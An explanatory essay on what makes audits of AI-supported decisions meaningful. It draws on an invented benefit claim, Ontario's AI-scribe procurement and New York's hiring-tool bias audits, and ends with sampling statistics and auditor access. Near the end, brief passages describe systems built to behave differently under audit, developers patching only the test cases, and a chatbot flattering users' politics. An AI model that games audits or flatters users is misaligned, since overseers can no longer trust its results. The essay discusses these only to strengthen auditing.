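# Auditing AI-supported decisions in government, healthcare and finance: what makes an audit meaningful

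## What an AI-supported decision is and what it means to audit one

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use software that scores or sorts people to help decide who gets a benefit, a treatment, a loan or a job. An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person or a case that draws on the output of an AI or statistical system, whether or not a human signs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of such a decision, or of the system behind it, against a stated standard. The auditor must be able to report an unfavourable result. Accountants, safety inspectors and social scientists each had their own kind of audit before anyone audited software. AI auditors have borrowed from all three, and "audit" now covers some very different activities.

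The definition of an AI-supported decision is deliberately broad. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes both software that makes a decision outright and software that produces information on which a human relies "in whole or in part". By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies its stricter rules only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The broader definition fits practice better. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) observed that most scoring systems served as decision support, in which the software computes a number and a person interprets it and decides.

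### The decision path

The decision path is the series of steps from the first piece of data to the final letter, and much can happen along it. In an invented case, Ana Pereira, a hospital cleaner with irregular hours, applies to her city for housing benefit and declares an income of €1,450 a month.

The city's software first collects her form and her earnings from a payroll register. In June her employer paid the yearly holiday allowance together with her wages, so the register shows €2,900 for that month. The register is accurate, but the field is labelled "monthly income", and the engineer who connected the register to the benefit system took that to mean regular monthly income. Data can also be out of date or belong to someone else with the same name.

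The next component is the model, a statistical formula that a computer has derived from past cases. The city's contractor trained it on claims that caseworkers had investigated in earlier years. The city knows of errors only where it looked for them, so if its investigators used to focus on people with irregular hours, the model will have linked irregular hours to errors. The contractor also had to choose what the model should predict, such as dishonest statements or mismatches of any kind. The second target includes many honest people.

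The model scores Pereira's claim at 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score means that past claims resembling hers have often turned out to contain errors. A caseworker may easily misread it as a finding about Pereira herself, or as an 82 per cent chance of fraud, when the scale only ranks claims against each other.

Under the city's rule, payment stops when a claim scores 70 or higher, and an investigator takes over the file. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each month and the investigators can handle 400. A manager picked 70 because about 400 claims score that high. If 100 of those 400 contain an error, three out of four people whose payments stop had stated their income correctly. Perhaps the city can defend stopping those payments, but no accuracy figure for the model can justify the manager's choice of threshold.

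The caseworker opens the file, sees a red flag and has ten minutes for the case. She refuses the claim for undeclared income. If the benefit rules use income averaged over a year, the refusal is unlawful even if the score was accurate. Hauer and colleagues treat the way people use a system as a source of harm separate from wrong outputs. They mention results that nobody discusses with the person concerned, results that the human decider has no power to overrule, and deciders who aren't trained to interpret the results.

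The city then has to notify Pereira. It writes that her declared income does not match its records, without mentioning June, the register or the score, so she cannot tell what to correct. She appeals anyway. The appeals officer may just reread the same file with the same red flag on it, or may run the claim again and get a score of 64, because the contractor has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the old one.

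A more accurate model would have done little to help Pereira, because the June payment went wrong before the model ran and the caseworker misapplied the income rule afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often originate outside the model, in its purpose, its designers' assumptions and the organisation around it. They therefore treat the process as starting before Pereira's form, when the system is commissioned, and continuing through the effects of decisions and any later investigation.

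### The parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the stated or implied aim of accountability. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) emphasises procedure, defining an audit as a structured process in which someone assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms. An audit needs an object, a standard, evidence, an independent examiner, a report and a consequence, and the two definitions together cover most of these.

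The object of an audit has to be specific, such as "the city's scoring of housing benefit claims since January" rather than "AI in welfare". Birhane and colleagues exclude from their count any study of a hypothetical model that the researchers had trained themselves. The standard may be a statute, a numerical threshold or a promise that the city made when it bought the system. Standards vary widely in precision, from a list of ethical principles to the four-fifths rule in US hiring, under which it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

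Evidence can be test results, logs, documents or interviews, but it has to match the standard. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take this lesson from aerospace, where a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. Pereira's case also called for a test of the whole system, because the payroll register and the model each worked and the fault lay in the connection between them. AI auditing does not yet do this well. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 per cent the full system. They also reviewed 58 works on audits that examine how components fit together, and nearly two thirds of these proposed an approach without applying an existing one.

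How independent an auditor must be is a matter of degree. Birhane and her co-authors accept an auditor from the same company, provided that the auditor is separate from the team that built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, lists what an audit report should contain, and the list works just as well for a city: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The level of assurance matters because readers may otherwise take "we found no problem" to mean that there was none.

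Sources differ on the role of consequences. Under Birhane's definition, an audit need only aim at accountability, and Diakopoulos holds that audits produce information that courts, regulators or citizens must then use. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, sets a stricter condition for accountability itself, arguing that it exists only where someone can impose a sanction. These positions are compatible. An auditor can seldom compel the city to repay Pereira, so the consequence has to come from outside the audit, through a law or a superior body that obliges someone to respond.

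### What an audit is not

Organisations run several other checks on their systems and often present the results as audits. Of these checks, testing is the most similar to an audit. For example, a tester might add a holiday payment to a thousand old claims and find that scores rise by 30 points on average. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a result as one kind of evidence for an audit. The auditor still has to judge whether all the evidence together adequately supports a stated claim, for instance that the system treats irregular earners correctly, and state the limits of that judgement.

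Monitoring is continuous. Staff might track the weekly share of flagged claims and react when it jumps, but they may do so for years without comparing the system with any outside standard. An impact assessment is written before the city buys the system and forecasts whom it could hurt and how, whereas an audit report contains findings. Certification is a formal attestation that something meets a standard, usually based on an audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's procedures for handling AI. Such a certificate covers those procedures, not individual decisions, so a city could hold one and still have refused Pereira unlawfully.

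An explanation gives reasons for an output, such as "income mismatch in June". It can be valuable evidence, but someone still has to compare the reason with the benefit rules to find out whether the decision was right.

### Auditability, transparency and explainability

Policy documents also tend to conflate transparency, explainability and auditability, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use. Explainability means making those decision processes visible and understandable to humans, often in real time. Auditability means that a system, along with the processes for developing and running it, can be systematically and independently evaluated against predefined standards. It depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A system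 can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. If the city published its source code, the system would become more transparent, but nobody could reconstruct Pereira's score from the code alone. Hauer et al. explain that one piece of code trains the model and another applies it, and that the trained model also depends on the training data, on parameter settings that the code often does not contain and, with some methods, on the order in which the data went in. Conversely, a city could keep its system secret from the public but give every log and model version to a court of audit, which would make the system auditable but hardly transparent. A screen that lists the three main factors behind each score makes a system more explainable, but leaves nothing to audit if the list disappears when the caseworker closes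 the window.

The separation is less clear than the definitions suggest. Verma and colleagues count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing. Their example of failed auditability is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept the formula secret, but journalists audited its results in 2016 and found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The maker disputed the finding of bias. It makes little sense to call a system like this auditable without saying for which question. Outsiders could audit how COMPAS's errors were distributed, but it was nearly impossible for them to audit how a particular defendant got a particular score.

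### Objects, timing, auditors and access

An auditor can examine a single decision, the system that supports many decisions, or the governance of the organisation that runs the system. Writing on AI audits has concentrated on the last two. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test what a system does with different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine a provider's management structures and quality controls. *Auditing large language models* (2023) describes three layers of audit, covering governance, the model and the applications that others build on it. Neither scheme treats the single decision as a separate object of audit, although it is what a claimant cares about. Cobbe and her co-authors draw on English administrative law, which has long been used to review officials' decisions, and want records that allow review of both individual decisions and the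 whole process. A good result for one object of audit does not establish a good result for another, because a system with a low error rate still gets some decisions wrong and a well-run department can have a bad model.

Timing limits what an auditor can find. Before deployment, the auditor has only test data and assumptions about how caseworkers will behave, because the system has no claimants yet. After deployment, the auditor can study what happened, either at regular intervals or in response to a complaint, but by then any harm may have spread. An audit of a single decision can only happen after the decision has been made.

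Researchers define internal and external audits differently. Verma and her co-authors call an audit internal if the organisation's own audit team does it, and external if a third party such as an audit firm does. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship to the audited party as internal. An accountancy firm hired by a city is therefore external under the first definition and internal under the second. The second definition draws attention to who selects and pays the auditor. It also highlights a trade-off, since auditors with a contract tend to get the files, while those without one usually struggle to get information and may face retaliation when they publish. A supreme audit institution, a country's independent public auditor, partly avoids this trade-off because it needs no contract and has a legal right to documents.

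*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for the access an auditor has to a system. Black-box access lets the auditor put inputs into the system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's internals, including the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the system, such as documentation, training data, source code, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer.

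### From matched testers to legal duties

Mökander traces modern financial auditing to a British statute of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Audits of algorithms grew out of field experiments that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the classic design, two testers, closely matched except for race, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how they are treated over many visits. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted the method to written applications in a 2004 study, sending employers fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

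In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system of American Airlines, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that gave anyone the right to request the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would be enough for modern software, since programmers do not write explicit instructions to discriminate by race, and harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm processes particular data. They described five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake user accounts and recruiting real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising.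 They also noted that the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually singles out one company, which can be expected to fight back.

This history still shapes the meaning of "audit". In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes AI audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, typically without its owner's consent. Metaxa contrasts them with tax and financial audits, where the audited party has to hand over its data. That description fits what outsiders can do with a search engine, but it is too narrow for a housing benefit claim because it would exclude a public auditor who asks the city for Pereira's file.

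Legislators have since made some audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions since 2023, and Metaxa calls it the first law to require audits. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, hiring and medical care. Depending on the system, either the provider carries out the assessment through internal controls or a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) carries it out. Verma and her co-authors point out that outside audits are mandatory only for certain high-risk systems, such as those for biometric categorisation.

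Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. An amending regulation has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers. Until they publish the others, an auditor of a high-risk system in Europe can work from the Act's general requirements but has few agreed thresholds for judging the system.

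## What separates a meaningful audit from a ceremonial one

Suppose Pereira's city commissions an audit after her appeal. The auditor confirms that the city has an AI policy, that a committee discusses it every quarter and that the contractor has filled in a risk form. None of this has any bearing on the software's mistake of counting her holiday allowance as regular income. The auditor would have written the same report if the city had calculated her income correctly. An audit like this is ceremonial because nobody can learn from it whether the city decides claims properly.

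### Three premises and four conditions

The argument for demanding more starts from the purpose of an audit and has three premises:

1. People audit a decision to learn whether someone made it properly and to have someone answer for it.
2. Whether someone made a decision properly depends on its grounds and steps as well as on its result.
3. Only an identified party that had control over a step can answer for that step.

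An audit may fail its purpose when the auditor sees only results or can't name anyone who has to answer for them.

Lawyers will recognise the premise about grounds and steps. Suppose Pereira had savings that disqualified her from the benefit, but nobody at the city knew about them. The refusal would have been the right result by luck. The city would still have decided improperly, because it refused her over income she had declared correctly, and the next cleaner with a holiday allowance would be refused for the same reason. Some object that a long record of good results can make the steps unimportant, at least for certain systems.

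Control matters because a person without it can do little more than pass on the complaint. Pereira's caseworker did not choose the threshold of 70 and could not have changed the income field, so the city council would learn nothing by questioning her about either. It could ask the manager who set the threshold about that choice. In other cases, so many people have shaped a decision that it is hard to find anyone with enough control, and some philosophers doubt that such a person always exists.

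A meaningful audit needs a standard that the organisation can fail, evidence of how the decision was made, an accountable party, and a way to make corrections.

An audit against a standard that nobody can fail provides no information. Suppose that one city in five decides benefit claims improperly, and that an audit passes every proper city and 95 per cent of the improper ones. Of 100 cities, 99 would pass, including 19 that decide claims improperly. For a reader who knew nothing else about a city, a clean report would lower the risk of improper decisions only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. If the audit passed only 30 per cent of the improper cities, a clean report would lower the risk to 7 per cent. A strict standard can still be the wrong one. If the city's auditor tested only how fast the software ran, the city could fail, but the result would be irrelevant to Pereira.

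An audit must examine the grounds for a decision and the steps that led to it, so the auditor needs evidence of how the decision was reached. In Pereira's case, the auditor would need the register entry, the score, the threshold and the caseworker's reasons, because a table of refusal rates would not reveal the misread field.

The last two conditions follow from the aim of having someone answer for the decision. An answerable party is one that the auditor can name, that controlled the step in question and that has a duty to respond. A route to correction is a procedure by which an unfavourable finding leads to a change. It has to correct both the individual case and the system, because repaying Pereira does not repair the income field.

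These four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an incompetent auditor could meet them all and still miss the fault. They also apply only to audits offered as assurance that decisions are sound. The journalists who tested COMPAS looked only at results and had no power to correct anything, but their study was not ceremonial, because it achieved its aim of learning how the tool's errors differed between groups.

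### What it means to answer for a decision

In his influential paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, ombudsman, professional body or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

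In Pereira's case the actor might be the head of the benefits department and the forum the city council. The department would first have to explain to the council how it stops payments. The council would then question the explanation, for instance by asking why 400 claims a month was the right number to stop. Finally, it would judge the department's conduct and might order repayment or a budget cut. The auditor contributes mainly to the first stage, since councillors cannot question what they do not know about. The auditor can also tell them whether the department's explanation is true.

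For Bovens, accountability requires more than publishing a report. Openness may be very important for holding someone to account, but it does not by itself involve scrutiny by a particular forum. If the city puts an audit on its website and no one has the task of reading it and asking questions, there is an actor but no forum. Bovens's account is less demanding than Kun's, which requires that someone can impose a sanction. Bovens required only that consequences be possible, and these could be informal, such as bad publicity.

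### How audits become rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how an audit can lose its connection with what it is supposed to examine. From the 1980s onwards, British governments extended audits from company accounts to institutions such as hospitals, schools and universities. No auditor can observe every lesson or operation, so auditors examined whether each organisation's own control systems were in order. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to check. They wrote down objectives, kept records of meetings and created posts for people to look after the records. Auditors could verify all of this without examining the quality of the teaching or surgery.

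Power described two ways this goes wrong, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, the organisation assigns the audit to a separate group of staff and everybody else works as before. In colonisation, the audit's demands change the work itself, and people start doing what is easy to document instead of what is useful. Both can happen without dishonesty. The auditors follow their procedures, the managers cooperate, and the public receives reassurance that the evidence doesn't support. When a scandal follows, the usual response is to call for more auditing. Power's book is an interpretation of how auditing spread and does not measure how often audits fail, so it is grounds for checking whether a particular audit is a ritual, but not for assuming that it is.

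Goodman and Tréhu raised a similar worry about AI in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Audit-washing, by analogy with green-washing, is when an organisation uses an inadequate audit to gain credit for compliance it has not achieved. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. As a safeguard, they propose settling who conducts the audit, what it covers, why it is done and how, including by which standards.

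The US Federal Trade Commission often settles cases on the condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor compares the programme with goals the company set itself, so the company is unlikely to fail. Google, for example, submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

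Goodman and Tréhu's longest example is a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned from outside experts in 2018. The auditors published a harsh 89-page final report in July 2020, in which they called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them, and no one could oblige the company to do more. Goodman and Tréhu credit the auditors with independence but still see a risk of audit-washing, because there was no benchmark for failure and no mechanism for enforcing change. It seems that an independent auditor does not make an audit meaningful if the company can choose which findings to act on.

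### Ontario's medical note-takers

An organisation can measure the right thing and still set a standard that hardly depends on it, as the Canadian province of Ontario did when selecting AI scribes. These are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Doctors rely partly on their notes when treating patients, so an error can affect later decisions about a patient's care. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, drew up a list of approved scribes from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined how the agency had chosen the scribes.

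To be selected, vendors first had to attest that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. The agency then scored the vendors out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 for approval. The Auditor General published the maximum score for each criterion and the average for the 20 approved vendors. In the table below, system security includes risk assessments and outside security reports.

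| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, without bias controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
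| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy accounted for 20 of the 530 points, or about 4 per cent, and no criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero on security, accuracy and bias controls would have lost 123 points (93 + 20 + 10). It could still have scored 407, which is 36 more than it needed.

Domestic presence, by contrast, was worth 159 points and covered matters such as ownership, local partnerships and the location of the head office. A vendor that scored zero on it would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371. At this stage, a local company with inaccurate notes could therefore win approval much more easily than a foreign company with accurate notes.

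The published figures are averages, so nobody can tell from them whether any vendor passed with a zero for accuracy. But the average approved vendor would still have scored 393 points without its 12 for accuracy, comfortably enough to pass.

The agency did test accuracy. It gave all vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the conversations. All 20 approved products made errors:

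- Nine fabricated content. Some notes contained referrals to therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these products err in a clinic. The results may also overstate the products' accuracy. Vendors processed the recordings on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Even so, evaluators found serious errors before the agency approved the products, and the scoring rule gave those errors almost no influence on the outcome.

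The agency was just as lenient about documents. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security report or certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats or privacy risks. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to submit test results. Doctors received guidance to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough. This argument has some merit, because vendors had to meet the mandatory requirements before their products were scored. But vendors only had to declare that they met them, and six products that missed mental health details in both tests got through on a declaration that their notes would be comprehensive. The agency did agree to set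 minimum scores in future AI purchases and to require the results of bias tests.

The Auditor General also found that, in one case, nobody had applied a standard that was adequate as written. Ontario's AI Directive requires ministries to use systems trained and tested on representative data. The province had bought a facial recognition service to let residents prove their identity online. In a 2022 report, the vendor itself called its test group of 214 people "too small", and a second test covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. As of November 2025, the ministry had not addressed these gaps. It has since reported a phased launch with more diverse test users, but the auditors have not yet verified this.

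### New York's bias audits

New York City's law on hiring tools has a precise measure and no pass mark. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

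impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under Local Law 144, however, the employer publishes the ratio and may keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, confirms that the law requires no specific action based on the results.

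For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. New York City's rules illustrate this with an invented tool that rates "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of the highest-scoring groups. This gives a ratio of 0.33, for which the rules set no consequence.

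Comparing scores to the median can also miss a difference among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two rates is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all of them may be men.

Employers can break the law only by omitting an audit, a summary or a notice, which are the grounds for a complaint listed by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeat violations, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. Discrimination remains illegal under federal, state and city law, so a threshold of sorts exists elsewhere, and a published ratio could help someone bring a case. That gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason to hide it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year and notes that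 a discrimination case can cost much more.

Wright and colleagues studied how employers had responded about four months after enforcement began in July 2023. They trained 155 students to search for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ elsewhere in the labour market.

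Wright and colleagues do not conclude that most employers were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An outsider who finds no report cannot know whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

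The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), believed many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. This is what one would expect if employers withheld bad results on a large scale, though it does not prove that they did. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

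More reports have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find by early November 2024, which gave them 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

The city also did not check the reports carefully. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints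 and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The department has since become more aggressive about enforcement in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would probably produce more reports, but the law still would not require an employer with a ratio of 0.33 to change its tool.

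The law does little better on the other three conditions. An impact ratio is only a result, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law makes the employer answerable, but most employers lease their tools, and the vendor, which could retrain the model, has no duty under the law to have it audited. Correction depends on job seekers, who are supposed to read the reports and avoid biased employers. The students often failed to find a report after clicking through well over a dozen pages, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant.

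### What weak audits can still achieve

Defenders of weak audits can reasonably argue that preparing for one makes an organisation write things down, assign tasks and discuss risks it had ignored. These records and habits may be worth having even if the audit proves little. An organisation may also need to go through a few easier audits before it can undergo a demanding one.

New York offers some support for this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since the human recruiters who took over may also be biased and no law requires an audit of them.

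The best-documented example is the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own ethics principles, published in November 2020. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm used interviews and sample documents to audit the company's governance and, more closely, selected projects. The auditors did not review source code, data sets or model outputs in detail, and one employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

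The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because the auditors were coming, and business areas set up procedures to show that they followed the principles. The auditors preferred open questions to a checklist, and the researchers thought the most productive moments came when company experts and auditors argued about how to measure a property such as fairness. The preparations also revealed that the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to help select projects for closer review. When the auditors asked about the training data for an outside partner's system, an employee admitted that the company had no access to the data.

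Mökander and Floridi argue that process audits require less access to proprietary material than examining code does, and that they can improve systems the company has yet to build. They also acknowledge that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but cannot, without technical tests, establish what effects a self-learning system will have over time. Their own study has a similar limit, because they observed how the organisation behaved but did not measure whether its AI systems improved. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the authors disclose.

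The reply is therefore right about records and habits, which are useful to a later auditor, who will need an inventory and documents. But the audit still isn't evidence that decisions are sound. Building records and habits could also get in the way of making sure that they are. One AstraZeneca employee worried that preparing for the audit was taking attention away from doing the right thing, which is close to what Power meant by colonisation. An organisation can reduce the risk of misleading others by stating prominently in the published report that the auditors examined procedures and did not test any model.

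## What checking outputs can establish and what it misses

An output check examines only results, or pairs of inputs and results, and not the steps between them. AstraZeneca's auditors, by contrast, examined procedures and tested no models. In Pereira's city, an auditor could check outputs by working out the correct answers for a sample of closed claims and comparing them with the city's decisions. They could also feed invented claims into the software and record the scores, or compare refusal rates between groups, as New York's impact ratios do for hiring. They could do all of this without opening the model, asking why payment stops at a score of 70 or reading a caseworker's notes.

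An auditor can prove from a single result that something is wrong, but proving from results that nothing is wrong is much harder. If the auditor shows that Pereira was entitled to her benefit, the city made a mistake, however good its procedures look.

### Three hundred clean cases

Suppose the city decided 50,000 claims last year. The auditor draws 300 at random, works out each claimant's entitlement from scratch and finds no errors. How many of the 50,000 could still be wrong?

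If the true error rate is p, a randomly drawn decision is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would come up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is 500 wrong decisions out of 50,000.

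The sample cannot rule out 500 wrong decisions, though there may be none. To lower the bound to 50, the auditor would need to check 3,000 cases and find no errors, which would take 6,000 hours at two hours per case. A single error among the 300 sampled cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or nearly 800 decisions.

The bound is much looser for small groups. If only 12 of the 300 claimants work irregular hours and the city decided all 12 claims correctly, the error rate for people like Pereira could still be as high as 22 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

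This arithmetic holds only if the auditor drew the cases at random, could recognise an error and is describing the period the sample came from. If the city picked the files, the formula does not apply. The result is also weak evidence about next year if the contractor retrains the model or the claimants change.

Two versions of the city's software could both stop a payment when income in the payroll register exceeds declared income by more than €500, but measure register income differently. Version A uses the average of the past twelve months, and version B uses the latest month. The auditor samples 300 claims decided between January and May, when nobody in the sample had an unusual month. In March, version A compares Pereira's declared €1,450 with an average of €1,571, which includes last year's holiday allowance, and version B compares it with her latest monthly income of €1,450. Both versions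 continue her payments, and they also agree on the other 299 claims.

In June, version A still uses an average of €1,571 and makes the payment, while version B uses €2,900 and stops it. The auditor could not have determined from the 300 results which version the city was running, and another 3,000 results from the same months would not have helped. Claims from June would have shown the difference, but the auditor would have needed a reason to look at them, such as knowing when employers pay holiday allowances. Someone who read the specification of the income field could have identified the version in minutes.

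Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Random sampling is one such assumption. It allows a guarantee about how common errors are in the population sampled, but not about which people the errors affect.

A developer may also deliberately make a system behave differently when it is audited. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to warn against relying on tests that a developer can prepare for.

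### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. One reason is that the auditor has to guess which inputs matter and will tend to miss rare failures. Another is that queries don't show which part of the system caused an error. A wrong refusal in Pereira's city could come from the register, the model or the threshold, and would look the same in each case. A developer who knows the test can also correct the system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

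Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals lets an auditor gather evidence that a fault is absent, which queries can hardly provide. For example, a chatbot may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor who can only query the model (black-box access) can only collect conversations in which this did not happen. With access to the internals (white-box access), the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity contains information about a user's politics. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to adapt to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

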